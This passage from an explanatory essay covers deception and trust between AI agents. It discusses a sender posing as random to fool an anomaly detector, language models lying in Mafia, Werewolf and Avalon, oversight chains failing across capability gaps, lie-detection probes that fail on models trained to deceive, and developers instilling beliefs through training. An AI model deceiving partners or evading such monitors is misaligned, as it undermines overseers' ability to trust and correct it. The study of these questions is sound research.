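The policy could still give a model useful evidence, because a developer that broke it would risk exposure by its own staff. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a dishonest developer would use the tags. Suppose a model is 90% confident that its developer follows the policy. An honest developer would make a tagged offer in one conversation in a million, while a dishonest one would use the tags in its tests and make such offers in one conversation in ten thousand. When the model sees a tagged offer,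 the odds that its developer is honest fall from 9:1 to about 1:11, so its confidence should drop to about 8%. If the risk of exposure kept a dishonest developer from using the tags more often than an honest one, the model's confidence would stay at 90%.

A developer can also change a model's beliefs without telling it anything, by training it further or by adjusting the activity inside its network as it runs. A belief instilled this way has no sender for the model to check. Forethought suggests that companies should instil only beliefs that they would be allowed to state to a model that did not know about the honesty policy, but says it is very uncertain about this. The model's belief that the policy exists could itself have been instilled this way.

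## How much does greater capability help a deceiver?

Greater capability doesn't help C forge a message tag. It may help a great deal when a message comes without proof, because B must then estimate how likely a deceiver would be to send it. C may understand B's way of making such estimates better than B understands C.

### When reading a message can hurt

In a one-off decision, B can't expect to lose by reading a message if it knows how likely each kind of sender is to send it. It can always disregard the message. The guarantee fails if B has the wrong odds. Suppose again that B gains 10 by joining a sincere project, loses 20 by falling for a trick and gets 4 by standing aside, and that half the senders are sincere. B's average result depends on what it believes about *d*, the chance that a deceiver sends the invitation, and on what *d* really is:

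| | *d* is really 0.1 | *d* is really 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B believes *d* is 0.1 and accepts every invitation | 5.8 | −5 |
| B believes *d* is 1 and accepts none | 4 | 4 |

If B read nothing, it would always get 4. Reading makes B worse off only when B underestimates the deceiver, but it then loses 9 per sender.

The guarantee also covers only single decisions. C has a reason to keep making threats if it knows that B reads them and gives in, but it would have no reason to make any if everyone knew that B never read them.

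### Why B may be unable to model C

B might be bound to underestimate C if C reasons more deeply about other minds. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "what I think you think I think" that it can model. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, number the levels from −1:

- **Level −1** agents react to what others do without modelling their minds.
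- **Level 0** agents assume that others are at level −1 and infer what they want from what they do.
- **Level 1** agents assume that others are at level 0, so they can predict what others will infer from their actions.

Each further level adds a layer of modeling. A level 1 agent can choose its actions to plant a false belief in a level 0 agent, which can't represent that plan. To model the level 1 agent correctly, the level 0 agent would have to model how that agent models it, including the model it is trying to build, but a finite stack of models can't contain a complete copy of itself. If B adds a level, it can understand opponents that used to fool it, but an opponent one level above B's new level can still fool it.

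This limit applies to agents that predict each other by nesting one model inside another. The programs that cooperate through Löb's theorem avoid it by proving things about each other. But those programs can read each other's code, and C has little reason to show B its code. B can also plan for the worst without predicting C, though it then gives up most of what it could gain from an honest partner.

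### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues simulated the problem with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if it refuses.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as they can, so they start near zero and raise their offers after each rejection until they reach a limit. The receiver should reject low offers from these two to push them higher. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

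A level 1 sender can work all this out, so it opens with a fairly high offer, which a sender trying to keep the money would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is choosing its offers at random, and keeps accepting them even after the sender cuts them sharply. The receiver never changed its mind, and on average the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

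The receiver uses Bayes' rule correctly but has left the real explanation off its list. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 and then never more than 0.1. A random sender would make eleven offers that low after its first only about once in 140 million games. But a random sender is equally likely to produce any exact sequence of offers, so the receiver judges that this sequence fits a random sender as well as any other would. It would change its mind only if another explanation on its list fitted better, and the opening offer has made the others look unlikely. Bayes' rule only ranks the explanations on the list, so the receiver needs a separate check to notice that all of them fit badly.

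Deceivers have the same weakness when they meet an opponent that reasons more deeply. In a second game, one player's gain was the other's loss, and only one player might know which of two sets of payoffs applied. A level 1 player misled a level 0 opponent about the payoffs and finished about 7 points ahead on average. A level 2 opponent recognised the bluff, worked out the true payoffs from it and won 2 points a round. The level 1 player could not model such an opponent, so it attributed the opponent's moves to chance. If C suspects that a deeper reasoner is watching, it also has to consider what its lies reveal to that observer.

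### Noticing without understanding

Alon and colleagues propose that the receiver check whether the sender behaves like any of the ordinary senders it has models of. The receiver can do this without a model of the deceiver.

1. For each known kind of sender, the receiver simulates many games.
2. It compresses each simulated record of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and does the same with the real record. Repetitive records shrink more. If the real one shrinks much more or much less than most of the simulated ones, the receiver rules out that kind of sender.
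3. It also compares its total earnings with those in the simulated games, and rules out any kind of sender for which they are unusually high or low.
4. Once it has ruled out every kind, it rejects all further offers, although this costs it money too.

With one choice of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender knew exactly how the test worked and could simulate it. It still posed as random, but it varied its offers and gave away enough to keep the receiver's total earnings within the expected range. When posing as random was no longer profitable, it let the test catch it. The receiver never found out what the sender was doing, but it did better because one of its checks measured its own earnings, which it cared about. To pass that check, the sender had to pay roughly as much as a random sender would have.

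The main drawback is false alarms. Under strict settings, the receiver often mistook a genuinely random sender for a fake. Since random senders don't respond to rejection, the receiver then earned almost nothing. Some settings also cut its earnings against one of the deceivers by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender.

False alarms matter even more if deceivers are rare. Suppose one in a hundred of B's partners is a deceiver, and the test catches 90% of deceivers but also flags 5% of honest partners. Among 1,000 partners, it flags nine deceivers and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of the alarms are false. If deceivers learn the test and it catches only 30% of them, about 94% of the alarms are false.

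An honest partner who is much more capable than B may also seem unlike anyone B knows. Alon and colleagues point out that a partner who reasons more deeply might just be more generous than expected, which would set off the alarm too. But they add that the generosity could be the first stage of a trick.

The offer to disarm would be harder for B than the ultimatum game was for the receiver. The receiver saw its earnings after every round and could stop when they looked wrong. B has no results to compare with its expectations until it has disarmed, and by then it may be unable to punish anyone.

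### Language models in games of deception

Researchers disagree about how well language models represent other minds. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review tests of whether models can tell what one character thinks another believes. Large models of GPT-4's generation passed the standard tests but often failed reworded versions. Newer models may do better. Researchers can still measure how well models lie and catch liars in party games where some players have secret roles.

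In the game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and eliminate someone each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to vote out. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games among ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia, and compared them with 28 games among humans. GPT-4-Turbo, which like GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, then read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles removed, and named two suspects.

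| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| The same, by guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Named both | 8% | 13% |
| Both, by guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but the evidence is weak. With so few games, a gap of six or seven percentage points could easily be chance. On the fourth day the result reversed, though only nine GPT-4o games and eight human ones lasted that long. The models also wrote about 110 words per message and the humans about six, so the detector had very different material to work with. It is clearer that the detector improved as it read more. On the GPT-4o games, it named at least one mafia member 31% of the time after one day, which is worse than guessing, and 69% after three.

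In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, which is similar to Mafia. They don't name the model they used. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players judged it too. The two werewolves won 70 games, the six other players won 10, and 20 had no winner.

When players called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time. Speakers had marked about 69% of all statements as deceptive, so a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right almost as often. Overall, players judged 52% of statements correctly. Suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed near 45%. But the Doctor, an honest player with a secret role, drew more suspicion on average than the werewolves did, partly because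 Doctors hold back information. Some totals in the paper conflict with each other, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

The best results come from more recent models. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of the game Avalon with three good players and two evil ones. In each round, a small team goes on a quest that an evil member can secretly sabotage, and then everyone discusses what happened. One good player, the investigator, has to name both evil players and nobody else.

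| Investigator | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 12 |
| Guessing | about 4 |

Qwen3-8B is a small model, but after training on 225 similar games it matched the best of the large ones. This suggests that training to spot a particular kind of lie can make up for a lack of general ability. But B is unlikely to have 225 labelled examples of C's lies. The training also carried over poorly to 20 games between humans. The model solved four of them before training and seven after, but with a different prompt it solved eight without the training.

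The liars in this experiment were also easier opponents than C would be. Saad and colleagues fixed the quest results in advance, and other language models wrote the evil players' lines to fit assigned tactics. Some liars were deliberately clumsy, and none was trying to fool that particular investigator.

### Success against the gap in ability

These experiments show how well certain models lie or detect lies, but B needs to know what happens as the gap between liar and detector grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this most directly. It gives each model one rating as a deceiver and another as a detector, and compares both with a rating of its general ability. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above its opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91% chance.

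In a version of Mafia with one mafia member and five villagers, deception and detection ratings both rose steadily with general ability, but detection rose faster. If B and C improved by the same amount, B would therefore get better at detecting C's deception. In a debate between two models with a third as judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did no better against the judge on the main set of questions. The debaters may not have gained an advantage because a more capable liar also faced a more capable critic.

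A large gap in ability still favours the deceiver. Engels and colleagues calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked a stronger one still, up to a model 400 points above the first. Even with the best number of steps, all the checks would succeed only 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, and less often with a larger gap. For B, debate also requires two AIs that really oppose each other, because C could stage the argument if it controlled both.

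Three experiments from 2026 offer less direct evidence on the same question. In *SocialGym* (2026), a tournament of ten models, the six with the highest ratings did better in games with hidden roles than in games where everyone could see everything. The four smallest did worse with hidden roles, and the smallest model's rating fell by 102 points. But hidden-role games reward both lying and catching liars, so these ratings don't show which skill improves faster.

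Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had models negotiate the sale of a used car with an asking price of $12,600. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and had instructions to hide this. In some trials, a small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer that the seller was hiding something. Warned buyers walked away more often, but less capable ones often failed to use the warning to make a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals.

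*DecepEval* (2026) measures how often models deceive, not how often they succeed. It found that more capable models generally deceived less under pressure in tasks that involved using tools, but slightly more in coding tasks. B therefore can't infer that C is dishonest just because C would be good at lying.

### Looking inside the liar

If B could see C's internal activity, it might catch lies that it couldn't detect from C's words alone. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four kinds of lie detector, some of which read a model's internal activity, on 31 models. All four tended to work better on more capable models, but most did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to deceive than on models merely instructed to lie.

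*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes, small programs that look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect on text like their training examples. When the writing style changed, their accuracy fell to chance on the largest model tested and fell less on smaller models. A more capable liar may leave clearer traces if it doesn't try to hide them, but C would try, and it probably wouldn't let B examine its internal activity.

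### Is it easier to notice a lie than to understand it?

In the ultimatum game, the receiver could tell that something was wrong without any idea of what the sender was planning. This should carry over to far more capable agents whenever B knows what honest behaviour looks like and C has to depart from it before B makes an irreversible choice.

If C can deceive B without writing any differently from A, no detector will help. Suppose a message is equally likely to have come from A or C, and B has to say which of them wrote it. Even with unlimited computing power, B can be right at most (1 + *t*)/2 of the time, where *t* measures how differently A and C write. *t* is 0 if they are equally likely to send any given message, and 1 if they would never send the same one. If *t* is 0.02, the best possible detector is right 51% of the time. A more capable C can make *t* smaller by imitating A better.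 B can make *t* larger only by asking for something that C can't imitate, such as a secret that only A has.

We can infer little from the language-model results about a C that can do this, because the models in these games were imperfect liars and often imperfect readers too. Engels and colleagues' straight lines may not continue far beyond the models they tested. Their theory also allows for tasks in which extra ability eventually stops helping. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however clever one of them is. B is safest if it can turn the question of whether to trust C into a task of that kind, such as checking a proof.

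### Is one contradiction enough?

C has to keep its whole story consistent, while B needs to find only one mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares relied on a similar idea when they argued that a capable AI would see through a false picture of the world. This difference gives B the advantage only if B can compare the story with facts that C doesn't know or control, because C can check the story for contradictions before sending it, probably more thoroughly than B can afterwards.

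Suppose B has 20 such facts, and a lying C has a 90% chance of matching each one. C then has only a 12% chance of matching all 20. But honest senders make mistakes too. If A gets each fact wrong 1% of the time, it has an 82% chance of matching all 20, and the number of contradictions affects B's odds as follows:

| Contradictions | Effect on the odds that the sender is honest |
|---|---|
| None | Multiplies them by about 7 |
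| One | Multiplies them by about 0.6 |
| Three | Divides them by about 200 |

A single contradiction is weak evidence of deception here because honest senders produce one fairly often. It would be decisive only if an honest sender could never produce one. A single invalid step, however, is enough to reject a proof, whoever sent it.

Readers can also miss contradictions or see them where there are none. In the Werewolf games run by Agarwal and colleagues, players flagged 40% of outright inventions, 58% of omissions and 51% of truthful statements. There were only 28 inventions, but these figures, from the paper's own table, don't support its claim that players caught inventions more reliably than omissions because inventions conflict with what other players already know.

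Even when B finds a real contradiction, it knows only that something is false, not what. If A reports that a weapons site is empty and B's satellite shows trucks there, A may be lying or mistaken, or C may have altered the report or the satellite image. C could also create the contradiction on purpose, or corrupt one copy of A's key, to turn B against an honest A.

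## How does suspicion change cooperation between AIs?

If A and B can gain only by acting together, B's doubts also matter to A. A has to consider whether B believes A's message, B has to consider whether A expects to be believed, and so on. Depending on the situation, a small doubt either reduces their cooperation slightly or prevents it entirely, even if every message between them is genuine.

### The coordinated attack problem

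Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with two generals on separate hilltops and an enemy in the valley below. In the version in Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), the generals win if they attack together while the enemy is unprepared. They lose if the enemy is prepared or if only one of them attacks. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

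1. The first general sends an order to attack. He doesn't know whether it will arrive, so he waits for a reply.
2. The second general receives the order and confirms it. He knows that the first won't attack without this confirmation, which may not arrive, so he waits too.
3. The first general receives the confirmation and sends a confirmation of his own. He knows that the second is waiting for it, and again he can't be sure that it will arrive.

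This continues no matter how many messengers get through. If every messenger might fail to arrive, the generals can guarantee that neither attacks alone only by never attacking. They need common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, but each message adds only one more level.

The generals fail because they demand a perfect guarantee. If they accept a small risk, a single message is enough, provided they have standing orders for the first to attack after sending it and the second to attack after receiving it. But A and B have no commander to give them orders, and each will follow such a plan only if it still wants to when the time comes.

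### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that self-interested players may refuse to cooperate even if they are willing to take risks. In a version with Morris and Shin's payoffs, two AIs, A and B, each choose whether to disarm. Disarming is safe 90% of the time, and only A can tell when. If both disarm when it is safe, each gains 1. An AI that disarms alone, or at a dangerous time, loses 10. An AI that keeps its weapons gets 0.

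When it is safe, A's computer sends B's computer a message. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost, which happens to 1% of messages. A and B can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

- **B has received nothing.** Either disarming is dangerous (a 10% chance at the start) or it is safe and A's message got lost (0.9%). B is about 92% sure that it is dangerous, so it keeps its weapons.
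- **A has sent one message and received no reply.** Either its message got lost or B's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. So A thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and will keep its weapons. A keeps its own.
- **B has received one message and no reply to its confirmation.** B thinks it slightly more likely than not that the confirmation got lost. In that case A has received no reply and will keep its weapons, so B does too.

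The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. On average, the computers send about 100 before one gets lost, and A and B still keep their weapons.

The argument assumes each AI is certain the other reasons this way. If A were more than 91% confident that B would disarm after receiving ten messages, A would also disarm once it knew ten had arrived.

### How shared confidence can replace common knowledge

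A and B can cooperate without common knowledge if they have enough shared confidence. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied common *p*-belief. A and B have common *p*-belief in a claim if both believe it with probability at least *p*, both believe with probability at least *p* that both believe it, and so on. Suppose that, if a plan's benefits were common knowledge, A and B would each strictly prefer to carry it out when the other did too. Then they can also carry it out when its benefits are only common *p*-belief, as long as *p* is close enough to 1.

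In the example, an AI that is willing to disarm gains 1 if the other disarms and loses 10 if it doesn't, so it needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91%, confident that the other will.

A and B can reach this level by turning off the confirmations. If A sends one message and expects no reply, it is 99% confident that B received it, so it disarms. B disarms when the message arrives. Both then disarm 89.1% of the time, close to the 90% that perfect communication would allow. The confirmations did harm because when A expected a reply and none came, its confidence that B had received the message fell from 99% to just under 50%.

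High confidence at each level may not be enough for cooperation. An AI can be 90% confident in each of two claims but only 80% confident that both are true. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that, as a result, A and B can each be nearly certain of a fact, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain of it, and so on, without having common *p*-belief in it for any *p* much above one half. Extra information can also reduce common belief, as the confirmations did.

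Cooperation is easier if neither AI can gain by leaving the other exposed. Suppose that when only one disarms, both lose 10, perhaps because C then attacks them. To disarm, each now needs to be only about 48% confident that the other will too. Morris and Shin show that if the chance of danger is 1%, there is a plan that suits both AIs and leads them to disarm together at least 89% of the time. This is true of any system of messages, including one with endless confirmations.

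Uncertain delays can do as much harm as lost messages. Morris and Shin describe a case in which every message arrives, either immediately or after a short delay, but the two sides have no synchronised clocks. If acting alone even briefly is harmful enough, each side waits until it is sure that the other has started, and neither ever starts. C could therefore obstruct A and B by delaying their messages unpredictably. Clocks that both trust would solve this problem.

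Detailed agreements are more fragile than simple ones. Suppose A and B each choose what share of their weapons to scrap, and each wants to match the other. C is equally likely to be calm or aggressive, and both would be better off scrapping more weapons when it is calm. A knows C's mood, but B has only a report that is 99% accurate. If B scraps 50 percentage points more when its report says C is calm, A's best response is to vary its own share by only 49 points, because B's report may be wrong. B should then vary its share by about 48 points, and so on down to zero. The only stable agreement is to scrap the same share whatever C's mood. If A and B could choose only between disarming and not disarming, their agreement could survive a 1% error.

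### How C can prevent cooperation without sending anything

In these examples, B trusted any message that arrived. Suppose A still sends one message when disarming is safe, but B believes C would forge the same message whenever disarming is dangerous. In 1,000 cases, B expects 891 genuine messages and 100 forged ones. When a message arrives, B is only 89.9% confident that it is genuine. This is just below the 91% B needs to disarm, so B keeps its weapons, and A keeps its own because it expects B to do so.

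C may never have forged anything, or even thought of doing so. If B believed that C would forge only 80 of the 100 messages, B would be 91.8% confident and would disarm. A small change in B's opinion of C can therefore reduce the chance of cooperation from 89% to zero. A can't fix this by repeating itself or explaining its good intentions, because B thinks C would write the same things.

Cooperation can also fail when B is sure that A's message is genuine. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B suspects a forgery. A can then be at most 80% confident that B will disarm, so it keeps its weapons. If B realises this, it keeps its own too. C could cause the same failure by spreading a rumour that it can forge A's messages, even if neither A nor B believes it, as long as each thinks the other might.

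It therefore helps if A and B have the same evidence and know that they do. If they use message tags made with shared secret numbers, each can check the proof that C can't forge the tags and can expect the other to have checked it too. B's private confidence in a signature scheme is less useful, because A may not know about it.

### What signatures do for a group

In a larger group, one dishonest member can turn the honest ones against each other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

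Let A be the commander and B and D the lieutenants. Suppose they can send unsigned messages, and each knows who sent the messages it receives directly. A tells B to disarm, but D tells B that A ordered it to keep its weapons. B can't distinguish two possibilities:

- D is the traitor and is lying about A's order. B must disarm, because A is loyal.
- A is the traitor and gave them different orders. B must do the same as D.

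Suppose one AI, A, orders two others, B and D, either to disarm or to keep their weapons, and any one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal AIs must all act alike, and must obey A if A is loyal. A tells B to disarm, but D tells B that A's order was to keep their weapons. B can't tell whether D is lying or A gave them different orders, so it has to disarm in case A is loyal. But if A did give them different orders, D faces the same problem in reverse and has to keep its weapons, so B and D act differently even though both are loyal. Three AIs therefore can't solve the problem if one may be a traitor that can lie about the orders it received.

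A commander and three lieutenants can agree on a plan even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants compare the same reports and reach the same decision. A group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors, so it would need 31 to withstand ten. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce this number.

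With signatures that nobody can forge, a group can withstand any number of traitors. If A signs an order to disarm, D can't claim that A ordered it to keep its weapons, because D has no such order with A's signature. If A signs two different orders, B and D can compare them and discover that A is the traitor. They can then both follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as keeping their weapons.

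Signatures help because B can pass A's signed order on to D as evidence, which it can't do with a message tag. The number of traitors that a group of ten AIs can withstand therefore depends on what C can forge:

| What C can forge | Traitors the group can withstand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number |
| Signatures, but not message tags | Three |
| Both | No guaranteed number |

If C can forge both, it can pose as any honest member, and the others can no longer assume that enough reports are honest.

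Even with good signatures, C can interfere in other ways. The honest AIs must be able to reach each other without relying on traitors, and they need roughly synchronised clocks to notice that a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues also assume that loyal members always follow the procedure, and don't consider members that would abandon it out of self-interest.

### Why AIs might fight when both would lose

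A and B could know exactly who sent each message and still fail to agree. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight costly wars when both would prefer a settlement. Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of resources, a fight would cost each of them 10, and A has a 60% chance of winning everything. On average, fighting leaves A with 50 and B with 30. Both would be better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

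Fearon's first explanation is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose only A knows whether its chance of winning is 80% or 40%. A fight would be worth 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. B could offer 70, which either would accept, and keep 30. Or it could offer 30, which only a weak A would accept. B would then keep 70 if A is weak but get only 10 on average from fighting a strong A. If B thinks A is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, the lower offer is better for B on average, although it may lead to a fight. A can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same.

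The other explanation is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose a truce would let A grow until it had a 90% chance of winning. A could then demand at least 80 units, leaving B with 20 or less. B can expect 30 units from fighting now, so it would do better to fight unless A could bind itself not to use its later strength.

In a 2017 online debate, participants disagreed about whether superintelligences would overcome both problems. One argued that any AI able to prove its good faith could also fake the proof, so two sufficiently advanced AIs would always suspect each other and eventually fight. Another replied that war wastes resources, so rational AIs would predict the result and divide their resources accordingly. If they disagreed about the result, they could agree in advance to accept the outcome of a simulated war, or of a real one over 1% of the universe.

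A third participant, citing Fearon's account, worried more about private information than about commitment. If A reveals a secret weapon to get a better deal, B may learn how to defend against it. The optimist suggested that B could first commit to giving A more if A's claim proved true. Others answered that merely mentioning an advantage might weaken it, and that the advantage could be a way to break commitments. They also argued that a neutral judge would need access to everything both AIs knew, so the two might have to merge before they could bargain.

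The optimist defined a sufficiently rational AI as one that can make binding commitments, which assumes that much of the problem is already solved. The argument for peace is most convincing if both AIs can inspect each other equally well, as they would try to do when building a joint successor. It is less convincing if B has to bargain with C, because C may know how strong they both are while B has to guess. The optimist also accepted that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that people know almost nothing about it.

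### Experiments with language models

Language models often cooperate where simple theory predicts that they won't. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play 20 rounds of a contribution game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed, so it did best in any single round by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributed everything, each agent ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

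The experiment used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. These results are averages for groups of identical models without a manager:

| Messages allowed | Share of decisions to contribute something | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9 |
| Private only | 70% | 9.5 |
| Public only | 92% | 14.5 |
| Both | 92% | 14.7 |

Public messages helped the agents cooperate even though the messages weren't binding or always honest. One reason may be that each agent could see what all the others had heard, which is closer to common knowledge, but the experiment didn't test this. Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, didn't follow through on about a third of its stated intentions when all messages were public, but it still contributed more than it did when the agents couldn't send messages.

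Seyedin and colleagues also told agents that their partners were AIs, humans or a mixture, or that their type was unknown. This made almost no difference to five of the six models, which contributed in 96% to 100% of decisions. The sixth, Qwen, contributed in 88.5% of decisions when told its partners' type was unknown and 96.5% when told they were human. Telling agents which model each partner was made no difference.

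These results don't show that suspicion is harmless, because the researchers varied what kind of partner an agent expected, not whether it expected to be deceived. The groups could also talk freely and had an elected manager who could punish members.

The effect of an uncooperative member depended on the rest of the group. Without a manager, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent contributed in 99.5% of decisions. Groups of five different models that included Qwen contributed in 80.5% to 90%. When the group also included Grok 3, both Grok 3 and Qwen were contributing almost nothing by the last round.

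All these figures are rough, because most conditions had only two to five trials and some models' results differed greatly between two runs of the same no-message condition. Gemini contributed in 96% of decisions in one run and 55.5% in the other.

Reputation also affects whom models trust. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, in which evil players secretly try to sabotage missions. In one series, the same five named agents played 50 games and kept notes about each other. After 20 games, Ellawela measured each agent's reputation by counting the favourable words in the others' notes about it. Over the next 30 games, the two agents with the best reputations got 150 places on mission teams, 46% more than the 103 places the two with the worst reputations got.

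The game assigned roles at random each time, so an agent that had been good in one game was no more likely than any other to be good in the next. Knowing how an agent usually played might still help others notice when it was lying. Some agents recognised the danger of relying on past games, and in game 35 one warned that doing so could be "a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

Evil players also exploited trust within a game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the models had more time to reason, and in 27 of 76 when they had little. Evil players won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it, so memory may have helped the good side, but the difference could be due to chance.

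In both experiments, agents could lie about their intentions but couldn't send messages under another agent's name. The results are therefore better evidence of whether B would trust A than of whether B would believe a message came from A.

### Refusing honest partners and trusting false ones

Each AI has to weigh what it could lose by refusing honest partners against what it could lose by trusting false ones. B's 80% threshold for the joint project reflected this trade-off for a single decision, but the losses from suspicion can grow when many AIs are suspicious.

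Suppose a project needs all ten AIs in a group, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting the others and withdrawing. Even if all ten are honest, the project goes ahead only about 60% of the time. An anomaly detector that produces few false alarms for one AI could still stop a large group from cooperating.

Suspicion can also drive away honest partners. Suppose a sender uses 4 units of resources to prepare an offer, and acceptance brings an honest sender 10 units and a deceiver 30. If the receiving AI, B, accepts half of all offers at random, an honest sender gains 1 unit on average and a deceiver gains 11. If B accepts only a third, honest senders lose by making offers and eventually stop, while deceivers still gain 6. Every offer B receives then comes from a deceiver, so its suspicion appears to have been right from the start. B can avoid this by asking for evidence that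 honest senders can provide more easily than deceivers, instead of refusing more offers.

B's experience may also make it too suspicious, because it will probably find out if it trusts a false partner but may never learn that it refused an honest one. B could correct for this by sometimes accepting small offers from partners it would normally refuse. But a patient deceiver would behave well in these trials, as some of the evil players did in Avalon.

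If B refuses an offer to disarm, it can reconsider later, but the risk of an accidental war accumulates while it waits. If two armed AIs have a 2% chance each year of going to war by accident, the chance that they do so within 20 years is about 33%.
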